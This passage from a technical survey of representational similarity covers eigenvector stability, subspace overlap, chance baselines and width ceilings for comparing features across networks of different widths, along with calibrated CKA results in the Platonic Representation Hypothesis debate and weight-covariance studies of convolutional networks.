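The theorem requires matrices of equal size, so for classifiers of different widths it applies to the input-space matrices. One should first scale both matrices to the same norm, because doubling a matrix makes $\|M'-M\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ large without changing its eigenvectors. Either matrix can be $M$, so one may choose whichever has the larger gap.

The bound also gives the smallest difference between two matrices that could produce a given similarity. A cosine of 0.85 between $j$-th eigenvectors requires a difference of at least 26 percent of the gap, and a cosine of 0.55 requires at least 42 percent. Neither digit-classifier paper reports both the eigenvalue gaps and the differences between runs, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between widths comes from small gaps.

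An eigenvector's stability depends on the gaps between signed eigenvalues, which is another reason to keep the positive and negative lists separate. The eigenvalues 5 and $-4.9$ are close in absolute value but 9.9 apart, so they can swap places in a ranking by $|\lambda|$ while their eigenvectors hardly move. Eigenvectors far down either list are less stable, because most eigenvalues in the digit classifiers are close to zero and so close to each other. The decline in similarity at later ranks may therefore be due more to these small gaps than to what the networks learned.

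Shifted copies of one pattern are another likely source of small gaps between eigenvalues. When Pearce and colleagues moved the training images by up to about seven pixels in each direction, several eigenvectors showed similar patterns at different places in the image. If training treats all positions alike, these copies should have similar eigenvalues, and separate runs could combine them into different eigenvectors.

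### How well eigenvectors reproduce on separate samples

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) measured this instability before comparing eigenvectors of data with eigenvectors of weights. It used covariance matrices, whose eigenvectors are the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most.

For the data, they took 5-by-5-pixel patches from two separate halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 30,000 images in each half. For the weights, they trained two separate groups of 30 image networks on random labels and took the first-layer filters. Each group provided 1,920 filters, while each half of the data provided about 27 million patches. The table gives the absolute cosine between eigenvectors of the same rank from the two samples.

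| Rank | Patch eigenvalue | Patch cosine | Weight eigenvalue | Weight cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 0.9999996 | 0.281 | 0.974 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.99994 | 0.141 | 0.934 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.99969 | 0.107 | 0.861 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.99970 | 0.104 | 0.861 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.99988 | 0.078 | 0.946 |
| 9 | 0.128 | 0.99010 | 0.077 | 0.924 |
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.99030 | 0.072 | 0.811 |
| 11 | 0.115 | 0.99969 | 0.063 | 0.598 |

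All the patch eigenvectors reproduced with a cosine above 0.975. Among the first twelve, the lowest cosines belong to ranks 9 and 10, whose eigenvalues are almost equal. For the weights, only the leading eigenvectors reproduced well.

Ranks 5 and 6 of the weights show what happens to a close pair. In terms of the second sample's eigenvectors, Maennel and colleagues found

$$e_5 = 0.86\,e'_5 - 0.36\,e'_6 + \dots, \qquad e_6 = 0.36\,e'_5 + 0.86\,e'_6 + \dots$$

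The fifth and sixth eigenvectors have each rotated, mostly towards the other. Since $0.86^2 + 0.36^2 \approx 0.87$, 87 percent of each one's squared length lies in the plane of $e'_5$ and $e'_6$, but only 74 percent lies along its own counterpart. The fourth eigenvector, which has no such close neighbour, also has 87 percent of its squared length along its counterpart. The plane was therefore reproduced about as well as a nearby single eigenvector, and the additional loss at ranks 5 and 6 came from rotation within the plane.

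Two eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix, but they don't always, because the samples may happen to differ very little in the interaction between those two directions. For example, the eigenvalues at ranks 8 and 9 of the weights differ by only 0.001, yet the eigenvectors' cosines are 0.946 and 0.924.

Maennel and colleagues found a stronger case of mixing when they compared the eigenvectors of weights and data. The first two eigenvalues of a weight covariance matrix were 0.019 and 0.017, and each eigenvector was an almost equal mixture of two patch eigenvectors, with coefficients of 0.65 and $-0.71$ for one and 0.71 and 0.67 for the other. No pairing rule could give a similarity above 0.71. But if both mixtures involve the same two patch eigenvectors, as the coefficients suggest, about 94 percent of the weight eigenvectors' combined squared length lies in the plane spanned by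 those patch eigenvectors.

### Principal angles and subspace overlap

The remedy is to compare the subspaces that groups of eigenvectors span. Put the top $k$ features of each network into the columns of a 784-by-$k$ matrix, and make the columns of each matrix perpendicular with length 1. Call the results $P$ and $P'$. The singular values of $P^TP'$ are the cosines of the $k$ principal angles between the subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The remaining angles come from repeating the search among directions perpendicular to those already used. Subspace overlap is the average squared cosine:

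$$O_k = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac1k\sum_{i,j}(p_i\cdot p'_j)^2,$$

where $p_i$ and $p'_j$ are the columns of $P$ and $P'$.

The formula gives wrong values unless the pulled-back eigenvectors are first made perpendicular. The stretched two-pixel network from the discussion of pull-back has two pulled-back eigenvectors with a cosine of 0.38 between them. If we only scale these to length 1 and compare the network with itself, the formula gives 1.15 instead of 1. The Gram–Schmidt procedure corrects this by subtracting from each vector its components along the earlier ones, which leaves the span of the first $k$ vectors unchanged for every $k$. However, the result of Gram–Schmidt still depends on the hidden coordinates. The eigenvectors of $M_k$ are perpendicular and don't have this dependence.

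Yu and colleagues also bound the principal angles. For a group of neighbouring eigenvalues, only the gaps between the group and the eigenvalues outside it matter, however close the eigenvalues inside the group are. They measure distance by the sum of the squared sines. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) writes the same distance in terms of squared cosines, which makes the conversion to overlap simple. If $\gamma$ is the smaller of the gaps on either side of the group, then

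$$O_k \ge 1 - \left(\frac{2\,\|M'-M\|_{\mathrm{op}}}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the largest eigenvalues are 1, 0.98 and 0.3, and the matrices differ by 0.05 in operator norm. The bound is too weak to constrain the top eigenvector alone, but it guarantees an overlap of at least 0.978 for the top two together.

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) use a bound of this kind to study when one can estimate a subspace shared by many models. They point out that their theorem concerns only estimation and doesn't show that a small shared subspace exists. Similarly, for a pair of digit classifiers, a large gap makes the comparison of subspaces stable, but we still have to measure whether the subspaces agree.

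Plotting $O_k$ against $k$ helps distinguish mixed features from missing ones. Suppose one network has the perpendicular features $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4$, in that order, and the other has $e_1$, $(e_2+e_3)/\sqrt2$, $(e_2-e_3)/\sqrt2$ and a new feature $e_5$.

| $k$ | Cosine at rank $k$ | Overlap $O_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 |

The overlap falls at $k=2$ because that cutoff separates two mixed features, and it recovers at $k=3$ once both are included. It falls again at $k=4$ because one network's feature is missing from the other's top four. The curve will recover at a larger $k$ if that feature ranks lower in the other network, but it will stay below 1 if the other network never learned it.

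A single value of $k$ could give either impression, so it is safer to show the whole curve and give the most weight to values of $k$ that are followed by a large gap in both networks. Large values of $k$ need care because one missing feature among 20 lowers the overlap by only 0.05, and because chance overlap grows with $k$.

### Differences that a subspace score hides

Overlap ignores how a network uses the directions inside the subspace. Let $x$ and $y$ be an image's inner products with a top stroke and a bottom stroke, and suppose two networks compute

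$$9x^2 + y^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 9\left(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 = 5x^2 + 8xy + 5y^2.$$

Both networks use the same plane, so their overlap at $k=2$ is 1. But an image with only the top stroke ($x=1$, $y=0$) scores 9 in the first network and 5 in the second. An image with only the bottom stroke scores 1 and 5, and an image with both strokes scores 10 and 18. The first network mostly detects the top stroke, and the second mostly detects the two strokes together. Their individual eigenvectors have a cosine of 0.71, and the cosine similarity between their matrices is 0.61.

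If both eigenvalues had been 9, the two functions would have been identical, because $9x^2 + 9y^2$ has the same form in any perpendicular axes. So rotating the eigenvectors within their subspace changes the function only if the eigenvalues differ, and the change grows with the gap between them. This suggests grouping eigenvectors only when their eigenvalues are close compared with the difference between the networks, and comparing the rest individually. Eigenvectors with positive and negative eigenvalues should also be in separate groups, since $M$ and $-M$ have the same eigenvectors and therefore a joint overlap of 1, even though their functions are opposite.

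*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) draws a similar distinction for groups of neurons. It defines a match as two groups of neurons whose activation subspaces agree, and a simple match as one that can't be divided into smaller matches. The networks agree in detail if many simple matches are between single neurons. If all the simple matches involve large groups, the networks differ in detail even though the matched groups span the same subspaces.

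Individual axes are more meaningful in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Khosla and Williams tested whether such axes are reproducible by rotating one image network's responses in steps towards a random set of axes and computing the soft-matching score with another network at each step. The score was highest without rotation and fell steadily as the rotation increased, whether the networks differed in random start, architecture or training dataset. Subspace overlap between the full sets of responses would not have shown this agreement between individual neurons, because rotation does not change that overlap.

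## How width changes the score expected by chance and the best score possible

Two unrelated sets of features rarely score exactly 0, and a narrow network's features often can't score 1 when compared with a wide network's, however well training went. The score expected by chance and the best possible score both depend on width. Without estimates of both, it is hard to interpret the similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 that Pearce and colleagues found between 30-wide and 300-wide digit classifiers.

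### Random directions and the best of several candidates

Let $t$ be a fixed vector of length 1, and draw a direction $p$ uniformly at random in $n$ dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that $t$ lies along the first one, the cosine of $p$ and $t$ is just the first coordinate of $p$. The squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so the average squared cosine is $1/n$. For large $n$, each coordinate is close to a normal variable with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, which gives

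$$\text{mean of } |\cos(p,t)| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

For 784 pixels this is 0.028. Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of $k/n$, because the formula for $O_k$ adds up $k^2$ squared cosines, each $1/n$ on average, and divides by $k$. For the top 20 features, that is 0.026.

Searching for the best match raises the score expected by chance, because it keeps the largest of $m$ cosines. If about half of a classifier's eigenvalues are positive, a classifier of width 30 has about 15 candidates and one of width 300 has about 150. The largest of 15 absolute values from a normal distribution averages 2.05 standard deviations, and the largest of 150 averages 2.9. In 784 dimensions, these correspond to cosines of 0.07 and 0.10. Ten times as many candidates add only 0.03 because the maximum grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of $m$.

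Uniformly random directions in pixel space are a poor baseline for the eigenvectors of a regularized digit classifier, because they look like television static and the eigenvectors do not. Measured against that baseline, a similarity of 0.5 would be overwhelming evidence of a shared feature.

### Effective dimension

Neighbouring pixels in a trained eigenvector tend to have similar values, which makes chance agreement more likely. Suppose every feature were constant on blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. A 28-by-28 image has 49 such blocks, so random features would be random directions in 49 dimensions. Their mean absolute cosine would be 0.11, four times the value for static.

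Real features are not blocks, but one can define an effective dimension for them. Suppose we draw two unrelated features independently from a distribution whose average $pp^T$ is the matrix $S$, with eigenvalues $s_1, s_2, \dots$. The average of $(p\cdot p')^2$ is then $\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$, and the average squared length is $\mathrm{tr}(S)$. The average squared cosine is therefore about $1/n_{\text{eff}}$, with

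$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)} = \frac{\left(\sum_j s_j\right)^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

This is the formula that Pearce and colleagues used to count effective eigenvalues, also known as the participation ratio.

The table shows the chance levels for features spread evenly over a given number of dimensions.

| Effective dimension | One pair | Best of 15 | Best of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
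| 784 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Nobody has published the effective dimension of the digit classifiers' features, so any choice of row is an assumption. If the dimension is 30, the published scores of 0.5 to 0.6 are well above the 0.37 that a search among 15 unrelated candidates would give. A single search would reach 0.5 by chance about 6 percent of the time, and the published scores are averages over five runs, which would reach it less often. If the dimension is 15, chance alone gives 0.51, so the published scores are almost no evidence of shared features.

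The results for equal widths are much harder to explain by chance. A best match of 0.9 is well above every number in the table. The conference paper's 0.8 to 0.9 is even harder to explain by chance, because pairing by rank involves no search and the right comparison is therefore the column for a single pair.

A simple way to correct a score $s$ for chance is to subtract the chance level $c$ and rescale so that a perfect score stays at 1, which gives $(s-c)/(1-c)$. With 30 effective dimensions, 0.55 at width 30 becomes 0.29, and 0.9 at width 300 becomes 0.80. The chance level rises with the width of the second network, from 0.37 to 0.50 in this row, because wider networks have more candidates. So part of the increase in best-match scores towards width 300 could occur without any increase in shared features. The true rise in chance is probably smaller, since many of the 150 candidates have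 tiny eigenvalues and may look more like noise than strokes.

Effective dimension matters even more for subspace overlap. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 30-dimensional space have an average overlap of 0.67, which someone expecting 0.026 would mistake for substantial agreement.

### The width ceiling

Every pulled-back eigenvector has the form $E^Tv$, so it is a linear combination of the rows of $E$. In a 30-wide classifier, $E$ has 30 rows, so the classifier's features lie in a subspace of at most 30 dimensions, the row space of $E$, however it is trained. Most directions in pixel space lie largely outside this subspace.

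Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the row space, which keeps the part of a vector inside it and removes the rest. If the rows are independent, $\Pi = E^T(EE^T)^{-1}E$. For a feature $p$ in the row space and a target $t$ of length 1, the part of $t$ outside the row space is perpendicular to $p$, so $p\cdot t = p\cdot\Pi t$. Dividing by the length of $p$ gives

$$\cos(p,t) = \|\Pi t\|\;\cos(p,\Pi t).$$

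The second factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 when $p$ points along $\Pi t$. So the best cosine any feature of this network can reach with $t$ is the length of the projection, $\|\Pi t\|$, which is called the width ceiling.

When a unit vector is projected onto a random $d$-dimensional subspace of pixel space, the average squared length of the projection is $d/784$. The best possible score is roughly the square root of this, which is about 0.20 at width 30 and 0.62 at width 300. At width 1,000 it is 1 if the embedding has full rank.

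A trained embedding can do much better than a random one, because training moves its rows towards directions that help with the task. If 80 percent of a stroke's squared length lies in the row space, for example, the ceiling for that stroke is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89. No match can exceed its ceiling, so the published similarities give a lower bound on the ceiling. An average best match of 0.5 to 0.6 means the 30-wide row spaces contain, on average, at least 25 to 36 percent of the squared length of the wide network's top features, compared with 4 percent for random subspaces. Smoothness may explain some of the difference, because any embedding that favours smooth patterns will capture more of a smooth target.

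Width also puts a rough limit on the best possible score. A classifier needs about five positive features for each of the ten digits, or about 50 in total. If the wide network's 50 features were all perpendicular, their squared projections onto a 30-dimensional space would add up to at most 30, so the average squared ceiling would be at most 0.6 and the average ceiling at most 0.77. Digits share strokes, so the features surely overlap and the true limit is looser. Still, a 30-wide classifier probably couldn't reproduce all of a wide classifier's top features at 0.9, even if it were trained to do so.

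Dividing a similarity by its ceiling gives $\cos(p,\Pi t)$, which compares the narrow network's feature with the best approximation to $t$ that its embedding allows. Suppose the similarity is 0.55. If the ceiling is 0.60, the ratio is 0.92, and the narrow network's feature is close to the best its embedding allows. If the ceiling is 0.95, the ratio is 0.58. The embedding could represent the wide network's feature closely, but the bilinear layer combined the available directions into a different feature.

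A low ceiling doesn't prove that the network had too few dimensions, though. The embedding is trained too, and a 30-wide network could have used its dimensions for different patterns from the start. One can check this by computing the ceiling of the best 30-dimensional subspace for the wide network's features, which requires only the wide network. If that ceiling is 0.9 and the trained embedding's is 0.6, the embedding has learned a different subspace, and width alone doesn't explain its low ceiling.

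The ratio has a higher chance level than the raw similarity. Both $p$ and $\Pi t$ lie in the row space, so at width 30 the comparison is between directions in 30 dimensions. If the embedding stretches all directions equally, random features have a mean ratio of 0.15, and the best of 15 has a ratio of about 0.37. The chance level for the raw similarity is then 0.37 times the ceiling, so it can't exceed 0.37, which gives some support to assuming 30 effective dimensions for the narrow network. Unequal stretching would lower the effective dimension and raise chance similarities for targets along the directions stretched most.

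Pearce and colleagues don't report ceilings in either paper, but their equal-width results limit the possible explanations. The top eigenvectors of separate 30-wide runs match with scores of roughly 0.8 or higher, so each run's row space must contain at least about 64 percent of the squared length of the other's top eigenvector. Narrow embeddings evidently overlap in much of what they keep. Computing the ceiling against the wide network would show whether they also keep most of what the wide network uses.

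The ceiling also applies beyond linear embeddings. When the comparison uses responses to examples, the squared ceiling is the share of variance in the target's responses that a linear regression on the narrow layer can explain. As with a fitted rotation, one should measure this share on examples left out of the fit.

### Chance similarity between hidden layers

Width also changes the chance level of CKA, the cosine similarity between two layers' Gram matrices. Gröger and colleagues analyse what happens when two layers have nothing to do with each other. Take $N$ examples, and let the neurons in layers of width $d$ and $d'$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of the sample covariance between the layers has an average of 0, but its average square is $1/(N-1)$. The covariance matrix has $dd'$ entries, so the average sum of squares is

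$$\frac{dd'}{N-1}.$$

This sum is proportional to the numerator of CKA. After normalization, the score expected by chance is of order $d/N$, so it grows with width when the number of examples is fixed.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average for any two layers when one randomly shuffles the examples of one of them:

$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{r\,r'}}{N-1},$$

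where $r$ and $r'$ are the participation ratios of the two Gram matrices. For equally wide layers with independent neurons, this is about $d/(N+d)$. With 1,024 examples and 4,096 neurons, it gives 0.8 for two layers that share nothing. A participation ratio never exceeds the width, so digit classifiers of widths 30 and 300 have a chance CKA below 0.01 on MNIST's 10,000 test images. The width effect is therefore serious for large models tested on few examples and negligible for the digit classifiers.

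Width also inflates measured CKA when two layers do share something. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of layers whose true CKA is $\rho^2$ and prove that, with a fixed number of examples, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever $\rho$ is. This happens because in very high dimensions the examples become nearly perpendicular to one another in both layers, so both centered Gram matrices approach the same matrix.

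Depth also inflates the score. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare all pairs and report the highest score. With $M$ pairs of layers, chance can raise the expected maximum by up to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, through the same best-of-$m$ effect. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and they also tend to be wider.

### Calibrating by shuffling

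Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the examples of one model, so that its response to one image is compared with the other model's response to a different one, and compute the score again. Repeating this 200 to 500 times shows how high the score goes when the pairing carries no information. Let $\tau$ be the value that only about 5 percent of these scores exceed. The calibrated score is

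$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the calibration applies the same shuffle to every layer and recomputes the maximum for each shuffle, so the chance level accounts for the search over layers. On synthetic layers with no relationship, calibrated scores stayed at zero at every width. For pairs of real image models tested on the same 1,024 images, the threshold $\tau$ rose with the models' total width (correlation 0.88).

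They then applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs), using 1,024 captioned images. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

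For linear CKA, calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes similarity, computed on a smaller set of models, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Neighbour overlap's correlation with capability hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. This measure finds the ten examples closest to each example in each model and reports the share that the two lists have in common. Its chance level is $10/1023$, or about 0.01, regardless of width.

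Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are close to each other, but that the evidence for convergence of the whole geometry largely disappears after calibration. Some of that evidence remains, since the correlation is still 0.45. All 204 pairs also remained significantly more similar than shuffled ones on both kinds of measure. Calibration therefore weakened the evidence that similarity grows with capability, but left strong evidence that the models are similar to some degree.

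Gröger and colleagues caution that their results can show whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence but can't prove or disprove it, because representational similarity has no true scale to check against. They also note that shuffling assumes all pairings would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. This assumption fails when examples come in groups, such as several frames of one video, and the shuffling must then preserve those groups.

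### Replies to the calibrated results

The strongest reply, from Shi and colleagues, is that when the maximum is taken over layers, the layer with the highest score need not be the one with the highest chance level, yet calibration subtracts roughly the highest chance level of any layer. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.30 and its highest chance level is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model's best layer scores 0.36, but another layer has a large effective dimension and a chance level of 0.25. The larger model's calibrated score is 0.15, so the ranking reverses because of a layer that did not produce its best score.

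They measured how CKA changes with model size in four families of language models, as an average rank correlation across vision models.

| Language models | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four families. They conclude that whether the whole geometry converges "remains open".

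This evidence also has weaknesses. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contain only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Two of Shi and colleagues' predictions failed. Calibration didn't weaken the Pythia trend, and calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum didn't preserve the sign of the LLaMA-1 trend, which fell to −0.88. For BLOOMZ, changing how they normalized the responses turned the trends of both CKA and neighbour overlap from clearly positive to clearly negative. So their results cast real doubt on whether the CKA trend disappears, but they don't establish that convergence occurs.

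A separate objection is that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in more than scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* introduces a measure that covers the whole set of examples but ignores exact distances. It connects each model's examples in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total link length, and counts the links that two models share. On the same 204 pairs and with the same calibration, this measure also rose with capability. Requiring link lengths to agree closely removed most of the similarity and flattened the trend. On this reading, models converge on relations between examples at every scale, but less so on distances. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an example to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the local one.

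*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions the neighbour overlap itself. With ten neighbours, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 examples to 0.008 among 15 million. Chance can't explain the fall, because correcting for it changes the scores by at most 0.009. With more examples, the ten nearest are much closer, so the test distinguishes finer similarities. Koepke and colleagues argue that ten neighbours out of 1,024 mostly reveal broad categories, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that vanished may be the same coarse overlap.

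They also report that the trend with capability flattens for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models when the captions are informative enough, even with calibrated scores. So the choice of examples affects both the trend and the level, even after a chance correction.

### Controls for eigenvectors computed from weights

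Shuffling examples works because each network's responses form a list with one entry per example. It doesn't work for an eigenvector computed from weights, because its entries don't correspond to examples.

Shuffling the pixels of one network's features is a poor substitute because it turns smooth strokes into noise and moves the blank borders into the middle of the image. The resulting chance level would be close to that of random directions in 784 dimensions, so almost any two smooth images would score above it. This is an extreme form of the problem with dependent examples that Gröger and colleagues mention. Flipping the features or rotating them by quarter turns preserves their smoothness, but it gives only seven alternatives, and some digits barely change, such as a 3 flipped top to bottom.

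A better control is to compare features for different digits, such as by searching for the wide network's features for 3 among the narrow network's features for 8, and to repeat this for all 90 mismatched combinations. These features come from the same trained networks, so they have similar smoothness and the same best possible score on average, and the search has about as many candidates. If matched digits score 0.55 and mismatched digits score 0.35, the networks share features specific to each digit. If mismatched digits score 0.50 instead, most of the published similarity comes from patterns that would suit any digit.

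This control also allows a version of Gröger and colleagues' calibration that shuffles digits instead of examples. One randomly reassigns the narrow network's ten sets of eigenvectors to the ten digits many times, recomputing the average similarity each time. The test is somewhat strict because digits share strokes. Swapping 3 and 8, for example, may lower the score only slightly, and the test then treats similarity from their shared features as chance.

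Untrained networks answer a narrower question. Their eigenvectors look like static, so a search among 15 candidates should give about 0.07, which shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce the published similarities. For CKA the same control is far more demanding. A random embedding roughly preserves the inner products between images, so two untrained networks can have similar Gram matrices because they receive the same images. If the images' variance has a participation ratio $r$, a calculation for Gaussian random weights gives approximately

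$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{r+1}{d}\right)\left(1+\frac{r+1}{d'}\right)}}.$$

If we assume $r = 30$, untrained classifiers of widths 30 and 300 would have a CKA of 0.67. Shuffling the images would give a CKA below 0.01, so a researcher who used shuffling as the baseline would report a highly significant similarity between two networks that had learned nothing. Gröger and colleagues tested unrelated random networks on shared inputs and found calibrated CKA at zero, but they used Gaussian inputs. The formula gives values near zero when inputs vary along many more directions than the networks have neurons, and digit images don't vary along that many.

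Trained networks can also resemble each other because both resemble the data. The principal components of the images can be computed without labels. The networks that Maennel and colleagues trained on random labels, described in the previous section, had weights related to the principal components of image patches. A comparison should therefore also measure how closely each network's eigenvectors match the principal components of the images, and how much of the wide network's features the first 30 components contain. If those components give as high a ceiling as the trained 30-wide embedding, the embedding contains no more of the wide network's features than a compression of the images made without labels.

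Class averages are the simplest control that does use labels. Pearce and colleagues note that many eigenvectors resemble a full digit, notably for 0, 2, 3 and 6. Suppose the top eigenvectors of two networks for the digit 3 both have a cosine of 0.74 with the average 3, and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine with each other is then $0.74^2$, or 0.55, the middle of the published range. To measure agreement beyond the class average, one removes that direction from both vectors. If their cosines with it are $a$ and $a'$ (with their signs) and their cosine with each other is $c$, the cosine of the remainders is

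$$\frac{c-aa'}{\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-a'^2}}.$$

With $a = a' = 0.6$ and $c = 0.55$, this is 0.30. Agreement on the average 3 is still agreement that comes from the task, but anyone could find that pattern by averaging the images, without training a network.

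## Results from deeper image networks

A deeper network has a new hidden space at each layer, unlike the digit classifier. The main studies of whether such networks learn the same features date from 2019 to 2024, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that image networks become more alike as they grow wider, but another found that the strongest component of a wide network's activity differs in every training run.

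Most of these networks are convolutional, meaning a layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image. The outputs of one filter form a channel, and a layer's width is its number of channels.

### Comparing weights after aligning the layer below

Suppose a rotation $R$ approximately maps the hidden vectors of one network onto those of another, so that $h' \approx Rh$. Procrustes alignment, described earlier, finds such an $R$. A neuron in the next layer of the first network with weights $w$ responds to $w\cdot h$. Since $(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w\cdot h$, the equivalent neuron in the other network has weights $Rw$.

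Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, used this fact to compare whole layers without pairing their neurons. If the rows of $W$ are the weights of a layer's $d$ neurons, the layer's weight covariance is

$$C = \tfrac1d\,W^TW.$$

The top eigenvectors of a layer's weight covariance $C$ are the directions to which its neurons, as a group, respond most strongly. If two layers have the same covariance up to a rotation $R$, then $C' = RCR^T$, and each eigenvector $v_i$ of $C$ corresponds to the eigenvector $Rv_i$ of $C'$. The layers can have different widths, because $R$ can also map a smaller space into part of a larger one. These eigenvectors come from the weights, unlike those of a Gram matrix, although finding $R$ requires images. They describe the layer as a whole, whereas the eigenvectors of $Q_k$ describe its effect on one output.

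Guth and colleagues compared networks from separate runs and networks of different widths. They mainly used scattering networks, which are convolutional networks whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets, so training only determines how channels combine. They scaled the widths of all layers by a common factor, which varied over a 64-fold range. With seven hidden layers, these networks reached 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each width, they rotated the hidden vectors onto those of a wide reference network, fitting the rotation on training images and measuring the remaining error on test images. At every layer, the error fell as width increased.

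The test was repeated with ResNet-18, a standard network with shortcuts around its layers, trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The error fell in most layers as the networks got wider, but in the last few the relative squared error was still around 1 at the largest width. Those layers agree less closely, but they still agree partly. If both layers being compared have the same average squared length, the relative error is $2-2s$, where $s$ is the Procrustes similarity, so an error of 1 corresponds to a similarity of 0.5.

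Some error is unavoidable in a narrow layer. In the scattering networks, the variance of the activations fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the rank of the component. Networks of different widths had similar variances at the leading ranks, but the narrow ones lost the later components. If a 64-wide layer matched the first 64 components of a 512-wide layer perfectly, and the variances were exactly proportional to $1/m$, about 30 percent of the wide layer's variance would remain unmatched. Each doubling of the narrow layer's width would recover only another 10 percentage points. This width ceiling suggests that the total error can stay large even when the top components agree well.

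To compare weight covariances, Guth and colleagues used smaller networks with three hidden layers, which reached 84 percent accuracy. They averaged the aligned covariances of ten networks at each width and compared the result with the average for ten much wider networks. The largest eigenvalue of the difference, relative to that of the wide covariance, fell as a power of the width. In a layer of width 128, the leading 30 or so eigenvectors were enough to preserve the accuracy, and they recurred across runs. The remaining eigenvalues looked like those of the random initial weights.

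This is better evidence for a shared subspace than for shared individual eigenvectors. The leading eigenvalues decayed exponentially, on a scale that appeared to match the 30 or so useful dimensions. If each eigenvalue is $e^{-1/30}$ times the one before, the second is only about 3 percent smaller than the first. The Davis–Kahan bound then does not constrain the top eigenvector unless the covariances differ by less than about 1.6 percent of their largest eigenvalue. Two runs could therefore have nearly the same leading subspace but different eigenvectors within it.

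Guth and colleagues also tested whether the learned covariances are enough for a network to perform well. They drew new weights at random from normal distributions with those covariances, aligning each layer to the one below. At the largest width, the new seven-layer networks reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 89 percent after the researchers retrained the final classifier. So most of the useful information in these networks was in the covariances, and the particular neurons mattered much less. The method performed worse in narrow networks on CIFAR-10 and failed for scattering networks on ImageNet at practical widths. In those cases the covariances leave out something important about the neurons, so agreement between covariances is weaker evidence that two networks work alike.

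### Other images and other labels

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained versions of VGG-11, an older design with eight convolutional layers. They kept the architecture and its widths fixed and varied the random starting weights, the images and the labels. They first computed the eigenvectors of the network's spatial filters, which are themselves small images. From the second layer on, the same patterns appeared at every depth and for all three datasets. Training on random labels produced slightly distorted versions of them. Neighbouring eigenvectors sometimes swapped order where their eigenvalues were similar.

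The patterns also looked alike across filters of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels. Guth and Ménard judged the match by eye, because these eigenvectors have 9, 25 and 49 entries and one can't take their cosine similarity directly. Their length depends on the size of the filter, not the width of the network.

They then froze the spatial filters, using the first five patterns and their negatives, and trained only the weights that combine channels. After aligning the layers, they compared the eigenvectors of the weight covariances. A layer has few neurons relative to the number of dimensions, so its weaker eigenvectors are mostly noise. For a square weight matrix, random matrix theory implies that one can estimate only the directions whose eigenvalues are more than four times the variance of the initial weights. Guth and Ménard set the smaller eigenvalues to zero and reduced the rest to correct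 for noise.

Their summary score corrects for chance and for this noise. For two covariances,

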